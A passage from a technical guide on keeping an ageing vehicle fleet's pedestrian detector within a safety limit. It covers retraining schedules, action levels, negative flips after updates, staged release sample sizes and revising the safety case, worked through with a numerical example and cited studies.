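If each period is a year and retraining returns the example fleet's miss rate to 2%, L is 0.25 percentage points, or 0.0025. With five million encounters a year and the injury risk assumed earlier, missing everyone for a year would cause 50 serious injuries. If the manufacturer values a serious injury at €1 million and an update costs €10 million, α is 10/50 = 0.2. The bound is then 15 − √80, or about 6.1, which rules out more than six updates. The bound is loose. In one of the paper's synthetic examples, it ruled out all retraining only when α was above 0.96, but a schedule chosen with perfect foresight already included no retraining at an α of about 0.5.

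Regol and colleagues choose retraining dates by forecasting error rates. They start with a record of how earlier models performed on later data; seven past periods supply 21 such results. A linear regression predicts the error rate from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and the recent shift in the inputs, and the method turns each prediction into a probability distribution. In every period, it adds up the future costs with and without retraining now. It retrains if doing so lowers the 95% quantile of the total, the level that the total should exceed only one time in twenty. Using the median instead gave worse results on five of the six datasets in a separate test.

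The main experiments covered seven datasets, including flight delays, wildlife photographs and two synthetic problems, each with a range of retraining costs. The forecaster had the lowest combined cost on six, and CARA was slightly ahead on flight delays. The forecaster's lead varied widely. On the photographs, its combined cost was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for the next best method and 2.50 for perfect foresight. On a dataset of fake reviews, the forecaster and the next best method were at 0.1293 and 0.1294. The forecaster also retrained too rarely when the retraining cost was low. On the electricity data, it retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%.

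A new product has no record of earlier models in the field. If the fleet's manufacturer collected one batch of training data a year, collecting seven would take almost half the vehicles' life. Collecting a batch every quarter would be faster, but seven quarters cover less than two full cycles of the seasons.

### Schedules against alarms with a limited budget

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) used 3,933 runs to test what happens when retraining is limited and slow to take effect. In the synthetic runs, the model could be retrained up to 5, 10 or 20 times over a stream of 10,000 examples. In the main synthetic runs, a new model took effect 11, 105 or 520 examples after the decision to retrain. Until then, the old model stayed in use and no other retraining could start. Halfway through the stream, the rule that determined the correct answers changed. The change was abrupt, gradual over 1,000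 examples, or recurring, switching between the old and new rules every 1,000 examples.

The table shows the average accuracy after the drift began, for a static model that changes only when someone retrains it.

| Rule | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

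The fixed schedule performed best under abrupt and gradual drift because about half of its retrainings always came after the change. The error threshold often reacted to noise, and between 66% and 77% of its retrainings came before there was any drift. Small chance differences in the data had a large effect. With the same settings and a budget of five, all five retrainings came before the drift in two streams and after it in the third. ADWIN retrained too rarely under gradual drift, using only 30% of its budget, because slowly rising errors never produce a sharp contrast between older and newer data.

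Under recurring drift, both reactive rules did better than the schedule, whose retraining dates matched the switches only by luck. The error threshold's four-point advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.14 after correction for multiple comparisons).

Delay also reduced the number of updates. With 20 retrainings planned at intervals of 500 examples and a delay of 520, every second one came due while the previous one was still in progress, so only about ten took place. Similarly, if the fleet's manufacturer planned an update every nine months with a lead time of a year, the fleet would get one every eighteen months. But with the error threshold, a long delay raised accuracy under abrupt drift from 49% to 72% because it blocked many of the false triggers.

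When the model instead learned from every example as it arrived, the choice of rule hardly mattered. None of 54 comparisons showed a practically significant difference, and on the synthetic data even a model with no full retraining reached 77%. Learning this way requires the correct answer after every prediction, which the example fleet does not have, so the results for static models are the ones that apply to it.

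Even those results transfer only partly to a fleet. Dasari used a simple linear classifier, assumed that labels arrive immediately, and injected drift at a known point, including into the two real datasets of network attacks and loan defaults. The fixed schedule also performed best on those two datasets, but each supplied only three different streams. In a fleet, wear starts on the first day, so there is no long drift-free period in which an error threshold can waste its retraining budget. The finding that ADWIN raises its alarm late is more robust, since the earlier calculation for the fleet gave a similarly late alarm.

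In a dataset of 590,000 card transactions that Dasari rejected, 190 of 428 input features shifted significantly between the first and second halves, but the model showed no consistent loss of performance. Retraining after an input alarm would have achieved little. ADWIN, which monitored the model's errors, used its entire budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings, because fraud made up only 3.5% of transactions and the error rate was very noisy. Missed pedestrians are even rarer than fraud was in that dataset. An alarm on the fleet's inputs is therefore a reason to label more encounters and use the labels to check whether retraining is needed.

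Some evidence supports replacing a schedule with a learned decision rule. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained a rule to predict whether an update is worth making. On a stream of flight delays, it updated the model in 1.6% of batches and achieved an F1 score of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a schedule that updated in 10%. They report that it also beat a schedule with the same number of updates. But the classifier was barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of about 51%, so this result is a weak basis for replacing a schedule.

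### The drift limit as a constraint

Minimising total cost can give an unacceptable answer for a safety function. With the values assumed above, wear causes about 14 additional serious injuries in the example fleet over fifteen years if the manufacturer never retrains. One update halfway through would cost €10 million and prevent seven of these injuries, which are valued at €7 million in total. The cheapest plan is therefore never to retrain, which lets the miss rate rise to 5.75%.

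A higher value for each injury would change this result but not the underlying problem. A sum allows good years to compensate for bad ones, whereas the safety case claims that the miss rate stays at or below 4% in every season. The manufacturer's problem is to find the cheapest plan among those that keep to the limit:

minimise total cost, subject to m(t) ≤ 4% at all times

Some methods enforce a hard limit, but usually on the wrong quantity for a safety function. *RCCDA* (2025), for example, describes an update rule designed to keep errors low while provably staying within a resource budget. A safety function needs the hard limit on its error rate, with the budget set to meet it. If no affordable update can keep the fleet's error rate below 4%, the manufacturer has to replace hardware, restrict the vehicles' use or withdraw them.

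### Calculating the action level

The action level is the measured miss rate at which work on a correction must begin. It lies below the drift limit because the miss rate continues to rise during the lead time, the time from deciding on a correction until it works in every affected product. For the example fleet with a lead time of one year:

| Step | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Drift limit | 4.00 |
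| Winter peak above the yearly average | −0.50 |
| Wear during the lead time | −0.25 |
| Measurement error | −0.30 |
| Action level for the yearly average | 2.95 |

The allowance for measurement error is 0.3 percentage points. At this miss rate, an estimate from a year's 8,000 labels has a standard error of about 0.19 points, so the measured rate will be too low by more than 0.3 points (1.6 standard errors) about one time in twenty.

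Wear brings the yearly average to 2.95% after (2.95 − 2)/0.25 = 3.8 years, more than two years before the first winter above the limit. The correction is working in every vehicle after 4.8 years. Much of the remaining time allows for measurement error. If chance makes the measured rate 0.3 points too low, the manufacturer acts only after five years, and the correction is in place after six, about two months before the miss rate would have passed 4%.

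This calculation needs the current rate with seasonal variation removed. A plain twelve-month average lags by six months, so it is 0.125 points too low. Combined with the same unlucky measurement, this lag delays the decision to 5.5 years and the correction to 6.5 years, so the correction comes after the first winter above the limit. The manufacturer should add 0.125 points to the average before comparing it with the action level.

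Longer lead times lower the action level and bring the decision forward:

| Lead time | Action level | Reached after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.08% | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | 2.95% | 3.8 years |
| 2 years | 2.70% | 2.8 years |
| 3 years | 2.45% | 1.8 years |

With a two-year lead time, the manufacturer has to start work on a correction a year earlier, when wear has added only 0.7 points to the miss rate. That increase is a little over twice the allowance for measurement error, so measurement error will more often cause the manufacturer to start too early. At a lead time of 4.8 years, the action level equals the miss rate at release, so work on the first correction would have to begin on the day of sale.

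A single fleet-wide action level comes too late for the vehicles on dusty sites. If they wear twice as fast, the wear adds 0.5 points during a one-year lead time. Their action level is then 2.70%, and they reach it after 1.4 years, if the manufacturer collects enough extra labels from them to keep the measurement error at 0.3 points.

Lead time also affects how many updates the fleet needs. A model trained on images from the time of the decision reaches vehicles whose lenses have aged another year, so its miss rate starts at 2.25% rather than 2%. The next decision then comes a year sooner, and the fleet needs three updates over fifteen years instead of two. Adding a year's worth of simulated haze to the training images could make up the difference.

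The manufacturer can combine an action level with a schedule. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes such a rule for a laboratory instrument that identifies resistant bacteria. The protocol calls for retraining every six months, and immediately if any of four performance measures misses its target. However, the targets equal the performance already observed, so chance will often trigger retraining even without drift. For the example fleet, the manufacturer could hold a yearly review and retrain only if the miss rate has reached the action level or is forecast to reach it before the next review.

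### Choosing the training data

Recent images show the lenses as they are now, but training only on them can leave out seasons the model will have to work in. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that training only on recent data used up to 25% less energy than training on the full history and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points. However, their datasets covered between 29 days and twelve months, so none included the same season twice. The example fleet reaches its action level in early August, so its latest six months of images would include only the end of one winter, although the new model has to work through the next winter.

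Neural networks can quickly lose old abilities when they train only on new data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025) measured this effect in *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, using a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They trained it on clear daytime images and then on images of night, snow, rain and fog, and scored it by how well the predicted areas overlapped the true ones.

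| Training | Clear daytime | Adverse conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Clear images first, then adverse only | 41.6 | 61.8 |
| Artificial clear images mixed in | 29.9 | 59.7 |
| All real images together | 62.0 | 61.4 |

Training on all the images together avoided the loss, but replacing the old images with artificial ones made it worse. The manufacturer should therefore keep real recordings from earlier years, as far as privacy rules allow.

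The manufacturer may not need to keep all of its old data. *Frozen in Time* (2026) reports that mixing just 1% of old data into the training of a physics model recovered more than 65% of the performance lost to forgetting. In *RECALL* (2026), a robot model trained on old and new data together still succeeded at 95.6% of the earlier tasks, but its performance on them collapsed when it was trained on new data alone. The manufacturer would have to test several shares of old data, because neither result shows how much a pedestrian detector needs.

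A long history makes a model slower to adapt. In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), a model trained on the latest 2,000 examples took longer to recover from a change than one trained on the latest 100, but ended up performing better. Slow adaptation matters less when the miss rate rises by only a quarter of a point a year. But in a training set spread evenly over 3.8 years, the average image comes from a lens 1.9 years younger than the present ones, so recent images should get more weight. If the recent images don't cover a season, images from that season in earlier years can be used. *Adapting to Change* (2025) describes a similar method for models of building temperature, though the method needs more than a year of data before it is usable.

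The training set also needs data from young units, because windscreen and camera replacements keep putting clear lenses into an old fleet. Suppose a detector retrained only on hazy images misses 2% of people through worn lenses but 6% through new ones. If new lenses account for a tenth of encounters, the fleet average is 2.4%, which is comfortably below the action level even though the miss rate for vehicles with new lenses is well above the drift limit.

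## Testing and releasing an updated model to products of different ages

A field update puts one new model version into vehicles whose hardware is no longer alike. When the example fleet's first update arrives, 4.8 years after release, most lenses have worn as forecast, those in dusty quarries have worn twice as much, and replacement cameras have hardly worn at all. The new version has to work on all of them, and a better average doesn't prove that it does. Suppose the manufacturer replays 10,000 recorded encounters through both versions:

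| Lens | Encounters | Old version misses | New version misses | Newly found | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2,000 | 40 (2.0%) | 60 (3.0%) | 10 | 30 |
| Half-worn | 4,000 | 110 (2.8%) | 75 (1.9%) | 60 | 25 |
| Old | 4,000 | 150 (3.8%) | 65 (1.6%) | 110 | 25 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 (3.0%) | 200 (2.0%) | 180 | 80 |

The update removes a third of all misses but raises the miss rate on new lenses by half. The 80 newly missed encounters are negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Some occur even on old lenses, where the update helps most.

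A commercial product shows the same pattern. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of a program on 117,709 Norwegian mammography examinations. The program scores each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Of 737 cancers found at screening, the older version gave 642 the top score and the newer one 689. The net gain of 47 came from 58 cancers that rose to the top score and 11 that dropped out of it. Among 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it, so the update brought no improvement on this measure for that group.

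### Building the test

The test plan is a grid with one cell for each combination of hardware age, hardware revision and season. Three lens ages, two camera revisions and four seasons make 24 cells, and the drift limit applies in every one. If the manufacturer spreads 10,000 encounters evenly, each cell gets about 417, which gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points at a miss rate of 2%. The manufacturer should put more recordings where it expects trouble, such as new lenses and old lenses in winter, as it does with the labelled field sample. No lens in the fleet is yet as worn as those the update will have to handle in its last year of use, so the cells for those lenses need simulated haze.

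The recordings form a regression set, a fixed collection of labelled encounters that nobody uses for training. Using this set to choose between candidate models or tune thresholds also makes its results too optimistic, so those jobs need separate data. Recordings from one vehicle share a lens and a site, so they should all go either into training or into the regression set. The manufacturer can add recordings every year but should keep the old ones to compare versions released years apart.

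Replaying the same encounters through both versions is a much more sensitive test than giving each version different encounters, because only the encounters where the versions disagree affect the comparison. On new lenses, the new version misses 30 people whom the old one found and finds 10 whom the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about six, so a difference of 20 is strong evidence that the new version is worse on new lenses.

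### Reducing negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate for N test cases as

NFR = (number of cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / N

In the table above, it is 0.8%. Flips occur even when the training data stay the same. In one of their comparisons, two copies of an image classifier, trained from different random starting values, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other causes 5.2% negative flips and does not improve accuracy.

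Their remedy, focal distillation, penalises the new model during training when its outputs differ from the old model's. The penalty is six times as heavy for examples the old model got right. When they trained a smaller classifier twice, this cut the flips from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. In a test closer to a field update, where the new model had twice as many training images, flips fell from 4.0% to 2.9%, but the error rate was about one percentage point higher than with ordinary retraining.

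Averaging the outputs of 16 models reduced flips further, to 1.7%, but a vehicle would have to run all 16. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) avoid this by training eight copies from different random starts and then training a single model to imitate their average output. In an update to a larger network, flips fell from 4.3% to 2.1%, and the new model's error rate fell from 24.7% to 23.1%. They had trained the old model the same way, so a manufacturer that wants the full benefit should start with its first release.

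A cheaper method is to average the parameters of the two models:

θ = α·θ_old + (1 − α)·θ_new

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, interpolated between the weights of the old and new models. In text classification, this cut negative flips, which are inputs the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, by up to a factor of three without losing the new model's accuracy. The new model must be trained starting from the old one's parameters. Updates that add new classes are harder. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), the best method still left 6.0% negative flips on a large image collection, compared with 9.2% without treatment.

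None of these experiments involved an ageing sensor. When Schumann and colleagues added examples of existing classes, they assumed that the new data came from the same distribution as the old. In the example fleet, a model that stays close to the old one may learn less about haze, so the manufacturer would have to check the improvement on worn lenses as well as the number of flips.

Knowing in advance which cases will flip would help, but Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found no warning sign in language models that worked best across all tasks and updates. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old model. A vehicle with enough computing power could instead run both versions and brake if either detects a person. In the table, this would reduce the misses to the 120 of 10,000 people (1.2%) that both versions miss,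 but the vehicle would also brake for the false alarms of both.

### Silent running

In silent running, the new version processes live data alongside the old one, but only the old one controls the product. *The silent trial* describes such a test for a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. The model's score for ranking patients fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91. The clinicians had not seen its predictions, so the failure could not influence their decisions.

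Tests on stored data can miss problems even when the dataset is large. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system performed well on 115,973 stored mammograms, but a trial at 12 sites, which did not affect care, revealed a distribution shift that required a new threshold. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated upgrades of a robot arm and report that silent running revealed 40% of regressions that isolated tests missed.

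For the example fleet, silent running on 1,000 vehicles for four weeks would cover about 38,000 encounters. If the versions disagree as often as in the table, reviewers would need to check about 1,000 clips of people, plus the false alarms. The manufacturer still needs its random labelled sample to count the people both versions miss. Four weeks in July would provide no evidence about winter. If a candidate model is ready by December, the manufacturer can test it in the winter before the August release. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials in healthcare have no formal guidance and that their methods vary widely.

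### Staged release and its sample size

Silent running cannot show what happens once the new version controls the brakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends following it with a limited release, and releasing to everyone only after testing the monitoring and the rollback, which is the return to an earlier version. The manufacturer should write down the rules for stopping before it sees any results. For the example fleet, they could be:

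| Stage | Vehicles | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | 1,000 | New misses clearly outnumber new finds in any age group |
| First release | 100 | A software fault occurs, or needless braking clearly increases |
| Controlled release | 1,000 updated, 1,000 not | The updated vehicles miss significantly more people in any age group |
| Full release | All, in batches | A field monitor raises an alarm |

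The controlled release compares two groups of vehicles, or arms, that the manufacturer has chosen at random within each age group. To detect a rise in the miss rate from p₁ to p₂, each arm needs

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labelled encounters. For a one-sided 5% error rate, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.842. A rise from 2% to 3% then requires 6.18 × 0.0487/0.0001, or about 3,000 encounters in each arm. If the result must hold separately for new, half-worn and old lenses, each arm needs about 9,000.

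The two arms together then need 18,000 labels, which would take nine quarters to collect at the fleet's usual rate, far longer than the one-year lead time. With 80% power, one in five updates that do this much harm would pass, and reducing that to one in twenty would require about 5,300 encounters per arm and age group. If three age groups are each tested at the 5% significance level, a harmless update has a 14% chance of being stopped. Checking the results every week would raise that chance, unless the manufacturer uses one of the sequential tests described earlier.

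Running both versions on the same encounters requires far fewer labels. If the versions disagree as they do on new lenses in the table, about 1,200 encounters per age group, or some 3,700 in total, give the same 80% power. It therefore makes sense to measure misses mainly through replay and silent running, and to use the live stages for needless braking, software faults and operators' reactions, much of which vehicles can log without labels.

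### One shared model or several versions

Separate versions for new, half-worn and old lenses could each fit their hardware more closely. But lenses move from one age group to the next, and a workshop can replace an old camera with a new one in an afternoon. The manufacturer would therefore have to test each version on the wrong hardware too, which increases the 24 cells to 72. Replaying the same labelled recordings three times takes little work, but maintaining three sets of thresholds, monitoring baselines and rollback versions for fifteen years takes much more. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) listed controlling diversity across a fleet as an open problem.

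A compromise is to share the model and adjust only its threshold. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. With a shared threshold, it flagged 66% of the cancers on the Philips machine and about 90% on each of the others. Separate thresholds raised the Philips figure to 77% and cut the total number of flagged examinations by almost a third. The real gain may be smaller, because the Philips figures are based on only 35 cancers and the researchers chose and evaluated the thresholds on the same examinations. Even with its own threshold, the program still performed poorly on the Philips machine, and the researchers suggest that some machines may have to be used without it.

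For the example fleet, a shared model is the better starting point. In the street-scene experiment described earlier, one network trained on all conditions did at least as well as separate networks. A separate version is worth maintaining if one group still fails after the manufacturer has added training data and adjusted the threshold. *AWML* (2025), a framework for the open-source driving software Autoware, similarly uses a shared base model, with an optional model for a particular vehicle that needs better performance.

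### What goes wrong after an update

Other software may depend on details of the old model's output. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, replaced the perception part of a simulated driving system with one that differed only in its random starting values. The two parts interpreted scenes about equally well, each with its own decoder. But the unchanged driving policy relied on the old part's internal features, and the driving score fell from 98.6 to 34.9. A small translation layer between the new part and the policy restored the score to 98.5. The test covered a single traffic scenario. A detector that passes on only bounding boxes and confidence scores is easier to replace, but a braking threshold tuned to the old scores can still be wrong for the new ones, so the manufacturer has to retune it and test the whole vehicle.

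The fleet's trend test also needs a new forecast for the updated model. The test compares the miss rate with the original forecast, which has reached 3.2% when the update arrives, while the new version starts at 2.25%. If the new version then deteriorates twice as fast as planned, its miss rate stays below the original forecast for another 3.8 years, until both are 4.15%. The baseline for lens haze should stay the same, because the update doesn't replace any lenses.

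Some vehicles will miss the update. IAMTS and CITA's *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023) lists missed software updates among the main causes of faults in lane-keeping systems. It also says inspectors are likely to have difficulty matching the approved software to the control units in each car. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* found between two and six software versions in use at any one time on 26 mammography machines, one of which had been in use for ten years. If 5% of the example fleet is not updated, those 500 vehicles reach a miss rate of 4.3% in their eighth winter, compared with a fleet average of 3.4%. The manufacturer therefore has to track the software version installed in every vehicle and report results by version.

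Rollback can fail for technical reasons. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, it succeeded in only 79.8% of cases where performance drifted after an upgrade. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring the whole configuration, including the data processing that the old model depends on. For a vehicle, the configuration includes thresholds and sensor corrections, but corrections for a part that a workshop has since replaced must not be restored.

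Even a perfect rollback does not reverse the hardware's drift. Like the frozen backup described earlier, the original model is a safe fallback on an average vehicle only until the seventh winter. On a vehicle at a dusty site, it would exceed the 4% limit within a month of the first update. The manufacturer should therefore replay current recordings through the rollback version at regular intervals and record an expiry date for each hardware group, after which vehicles can no longer rely on rollback if an update fails.

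## Keeping the safety case valid after an update

When the new version takes control of the brakes, the manufacturer's safety case still describes the old one. The test results and the forecast of how haze raises the miss rate both come from the old model. The manufacturer has to work out which parts of the case still apply, but it doesn't have to start again, because much of the case concerns lenses, brakes and building sites, which the update doesn't change.

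### The safety case, line by line

The top claim for the example fleet is that missed pedestrians cause at most four serious injuries per ten million vehicle-hours on the approved sites. The manufacturer derived the drift limit from this rate before release. The table lists the supporting claims and one assumption, and shows how retraining the model affects each.

| Claim | Evidence for the first model | After retraining |
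|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 4% of encounters in every season | Release tests, 4.8 years of labelled field samples | Void, because both describe the old model |
| Each point of haze adds at most 0.625 points to the miss rate | Recordings replayed with simulated haze | Redo |
| Haze grows by 0.4 points a year | Reference targets in the vehicles | Stands |
| A vehicle has one encounter an hour | Site records | Stands |
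| At most one miss in 100,000 causes a serious injury | Accident records, observation of operators | Redo |
| The vehicle stops in time once the detector reports a person | Brake tests | Stands if the outputs keep their meaning and timing |
| The manufacturer corrects wear before the limit | Trend test, action level, lead time | Redo with a new forecast |
| Assumption: workshops fit only approved cameras | Parts records | Stands, but the new model needs tests on every approved camera |

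Redoing the haze tests also changes the end-of-life condition for a lens, which was 2.4 points of haze with the original model. The new version starts with a miss rate of 2.25%, when an average lens has 1.9 points of haze. Setting aside half a percentage point for the winter peak leaves 1.25 percentage points for further wear. If haze affects the new version as strongly as the old one, the end-of-life condition moves to 3.9 points of haze, which an average lens reaches five years after the update.

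An update can affect the claim about injuries, which is the easiest to overlook because it seems to concern people and not software. The new version may miss different people, perhaps closer to the vehicle, and operators who get used to a better detector may watch less carefully. The update lowers the miss rate from 3.2% to 2.25%, but if one miss in 70,000 now causes a serious injury, the injury rate is the same as before.

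### Tracing the effects of a change

Change impact analysis is a systematic way to fill in the last column of such a table. Engineers link every claim to its evidence, and every piece of evidence to the model version, data and hardware that produced it. After a change, they follow the links from the changed item to the claims that depend on it.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, add machine-readable labels to assurance cases. A claim is labelled "deferred evidence" if its evidence has to come later, from operation. In the example fleet, this label would suit the claim about winter after an August release. Replayed winter recordings support the claim at first, and labelled samples from the new version follow in spring. If a monitor finds a broken assumption, or confidence in a claim falls too low, the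 claim reopens.

After an update, engineers gather the model changes, incident reports and logs from monitors, and sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Each invalid claim gets a regeneration plan, which specifies whether new evidence will come from a proof, a simulation or a manual review. Engineers order this work by cost and importance for safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate this framework with a nuclear inspection robot, but so far they have implemented only the design stage. Their software rewrites parts of the argument when one verification tool's results change, but engineers link the other tool's results by hand.

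They also cite a survey which found that impact analyses tend to reopen more claims than necessary. For a retrained neural network, some of this caution is justified because every parameter may have changed. An analysis can also miss claims that should be reopened. If nobody has linked the injury claim to the model version, for example, the analysis will mark that claim as valid.

An impact analysis starts when somebody makes a change, so slow physical drift, such as a lens gradually hazing over, never triggers one. The manufacturer therefore needs to give each piece of evidence an expiry condition. For example, the first model's test results would expire at 2.4 points of haze, even if no update had arrived by then.

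### Contracts between components

A contract specifies what a component needs from its surroundings and what it delivers in return, which limits how far the effects of a change can spread. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends contracts between learned components and the software that uses their outputs. For the example fleet, a contract might require the detector to report at least 96% of people in time and place them to within a metre at a distance of 20 metres, provided the image has less than 3.9 points of haze and the camera is within 0.2 degrees of its correct angle. If the new version of the detector meets the same contract as the old one, the brake tests remain valid.

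This works only if the contract covers everything the braking software depends on. Suppose the software must receive at least one detection in every five frames, and the contract requires detection in 90% of frames. If misses occur at random, the model misses a person in all five frames once in 100,000 times. If the new model instead misses certain people in every frame, it can miss all five as often as one time in ten and still meet the contract. Zheng and colleagues include consistency over time among the properties to specify for this kind of interface. The simulated driving system described earlier, whose score collapsed after its perception model was changed, depended on internal features that a contract about detected objects would not have covered.

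Contracts also help with ageing because they specify the required sensor condition. When lens haze exceeds 3.9 points, the detector can report that it is outside its contract, and the vehicle can slow down. Zheng and colleagues treat a contract as a record of what engineers expect, not a guarantee, so the manufacturer still has to test it. They also recommend a new version whenever the model, training data or operating conditions change.

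### Indicators tied to claims

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which a manufacturer keeps revising as operating data arrive. The manufacturer identifies what is uncertain in the safety argument, monitors it, analyses the data to update confidence in the claims, and changes the system or the argument in response.

Safety performance indicators connect the data to the argument. As Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, explain, each indicator belongs to a particular claim, and a reading beyond its threshold counts as evidence that the claim is false. An ordinary performance figure, such as average confidence, has no such link. The example fleet could use these:

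| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer corrects wear before the limit | Seasonally adjusted miss rate | 2.95%, the action level |
| Haze grows by 0.4 points a year | Reference target, by type of site | 0.5 points a year |
| A vehicle has one encounter an hour | Encounters in randomly timed clips | 1.2 an hour |
| At most one miss in 100,000 causes a serious injury | Near misses per 100 labelled misses | Twice the level at release |

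Most of these are leading indicators, which can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. The injury count is a lagging indicator, and a very weak one in this fleet. Two or more injuries would occur in 26% of years at the release miss rate and in 59% at the drift limit, so a year with that many injuries is poor evidence that the detector has become worse.

The records also need to give the type of each failure. Suppose the manufacturer logs every detector error only as a "failure". If an update reduces needless stops from 300 to 150 but raises misses from 20 to 40, the total falls from 320 to 190 and the update looks like an improvement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that data without failure types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the data cautiously.

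*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines indicators with release tests in its continuous-evolution pattern. The pattern's top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four things support this claim: a controlled update process, no statistically significant loss of performance compared with the previous version or another system, indicators within limits set in advance, and a record of who approved the revised case.

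The comparison with the previous version is the weakest part of this pattern. Given the sample sizes worked out for the staged release, a small test can easily pass a bad update. The manufacturer should instead require evidence that any loss is smaller than a stated margin, as Lee and colleagues do in another of their patterns. Comparing each version only with the last also brings back the moving baseline. Seven updates that each add 0.3 points would take the miss rate from 2% to 4.1%, so the manufacturer should also compare every version with the first. Lee and colleagues' case study of software that scores government tenders uses a different pattern, so it does not test this one.

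### Updating confidence during use

Herd and Heinemann go further and calculate a new confidence in the claim from each batch of field data. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, tested in a driving simulator. Before use, it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%. The formulas give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then added some uncertainty because the test data might be flawed.

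In use, the indicator examines ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames with one violation give a belief of 9/12, a disbelief of 1/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. The update rule then combines this opinion, ω_SPI, with the existing opinion ω about the claim:

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

The operation ⊕ adds the new evidence to the old, which reduces uncertainty. The sign ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so ¬ω_SPI expresses how strongly the ten frames count against the claim. The operation ⊠ then moves belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to that strength. In a scene where cones hid one another, belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. It rose on a stretch without violations. A short night drive left considerable uncertainty.

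The main objection is that the new rule does not follow probability theory. Bayesian updating would add nine successes and one failure to the earlier counts, lowering the expected detection rate by about 0.02 percentage points. If the penalty is strictly proportional, the new rule moves a twelfth of the belief, or about 8 percentage points. The new rule's result also depends on the order of events. With no earlier evidence and a single violation in 1,000 frames, the final belief is 99.6% if the violation comes in the first ten frames and 91.4% if it comes in the last ten. Bayesian updating gives 99.8% in both cases.

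Herd and Heinemann chose this deliberately. They argue that a violation calls for prompt action, whereas the absence of violations is only weak evidence of safety. That is a good reason to use the result as an alarm. But it is no longer an estimate of how often the detector fails, so the manufacturer cannot use it in the injury calculation and would need to keep the plain counts as well.

The rule also handles slow drift poorly because it reduces each reading to a pass or a fail. If the quarterly miss rate went from 2.4% to 2.8%, 3.2% and 3.6% against a threshold of 4%, every quarter would count as a success, and confidence would grow as the margin shrank. A separate indicator for the trend would prevent this. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a vehicle on a building site does not have.

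### Why each update restarts the count

Operating experience seems to offer more direct evidence: run the fleet for long enough without a dangerous failure, and the top claim needs little further argument. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, this chance must be no more than 5% at that rate, so

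T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3.0 million hours

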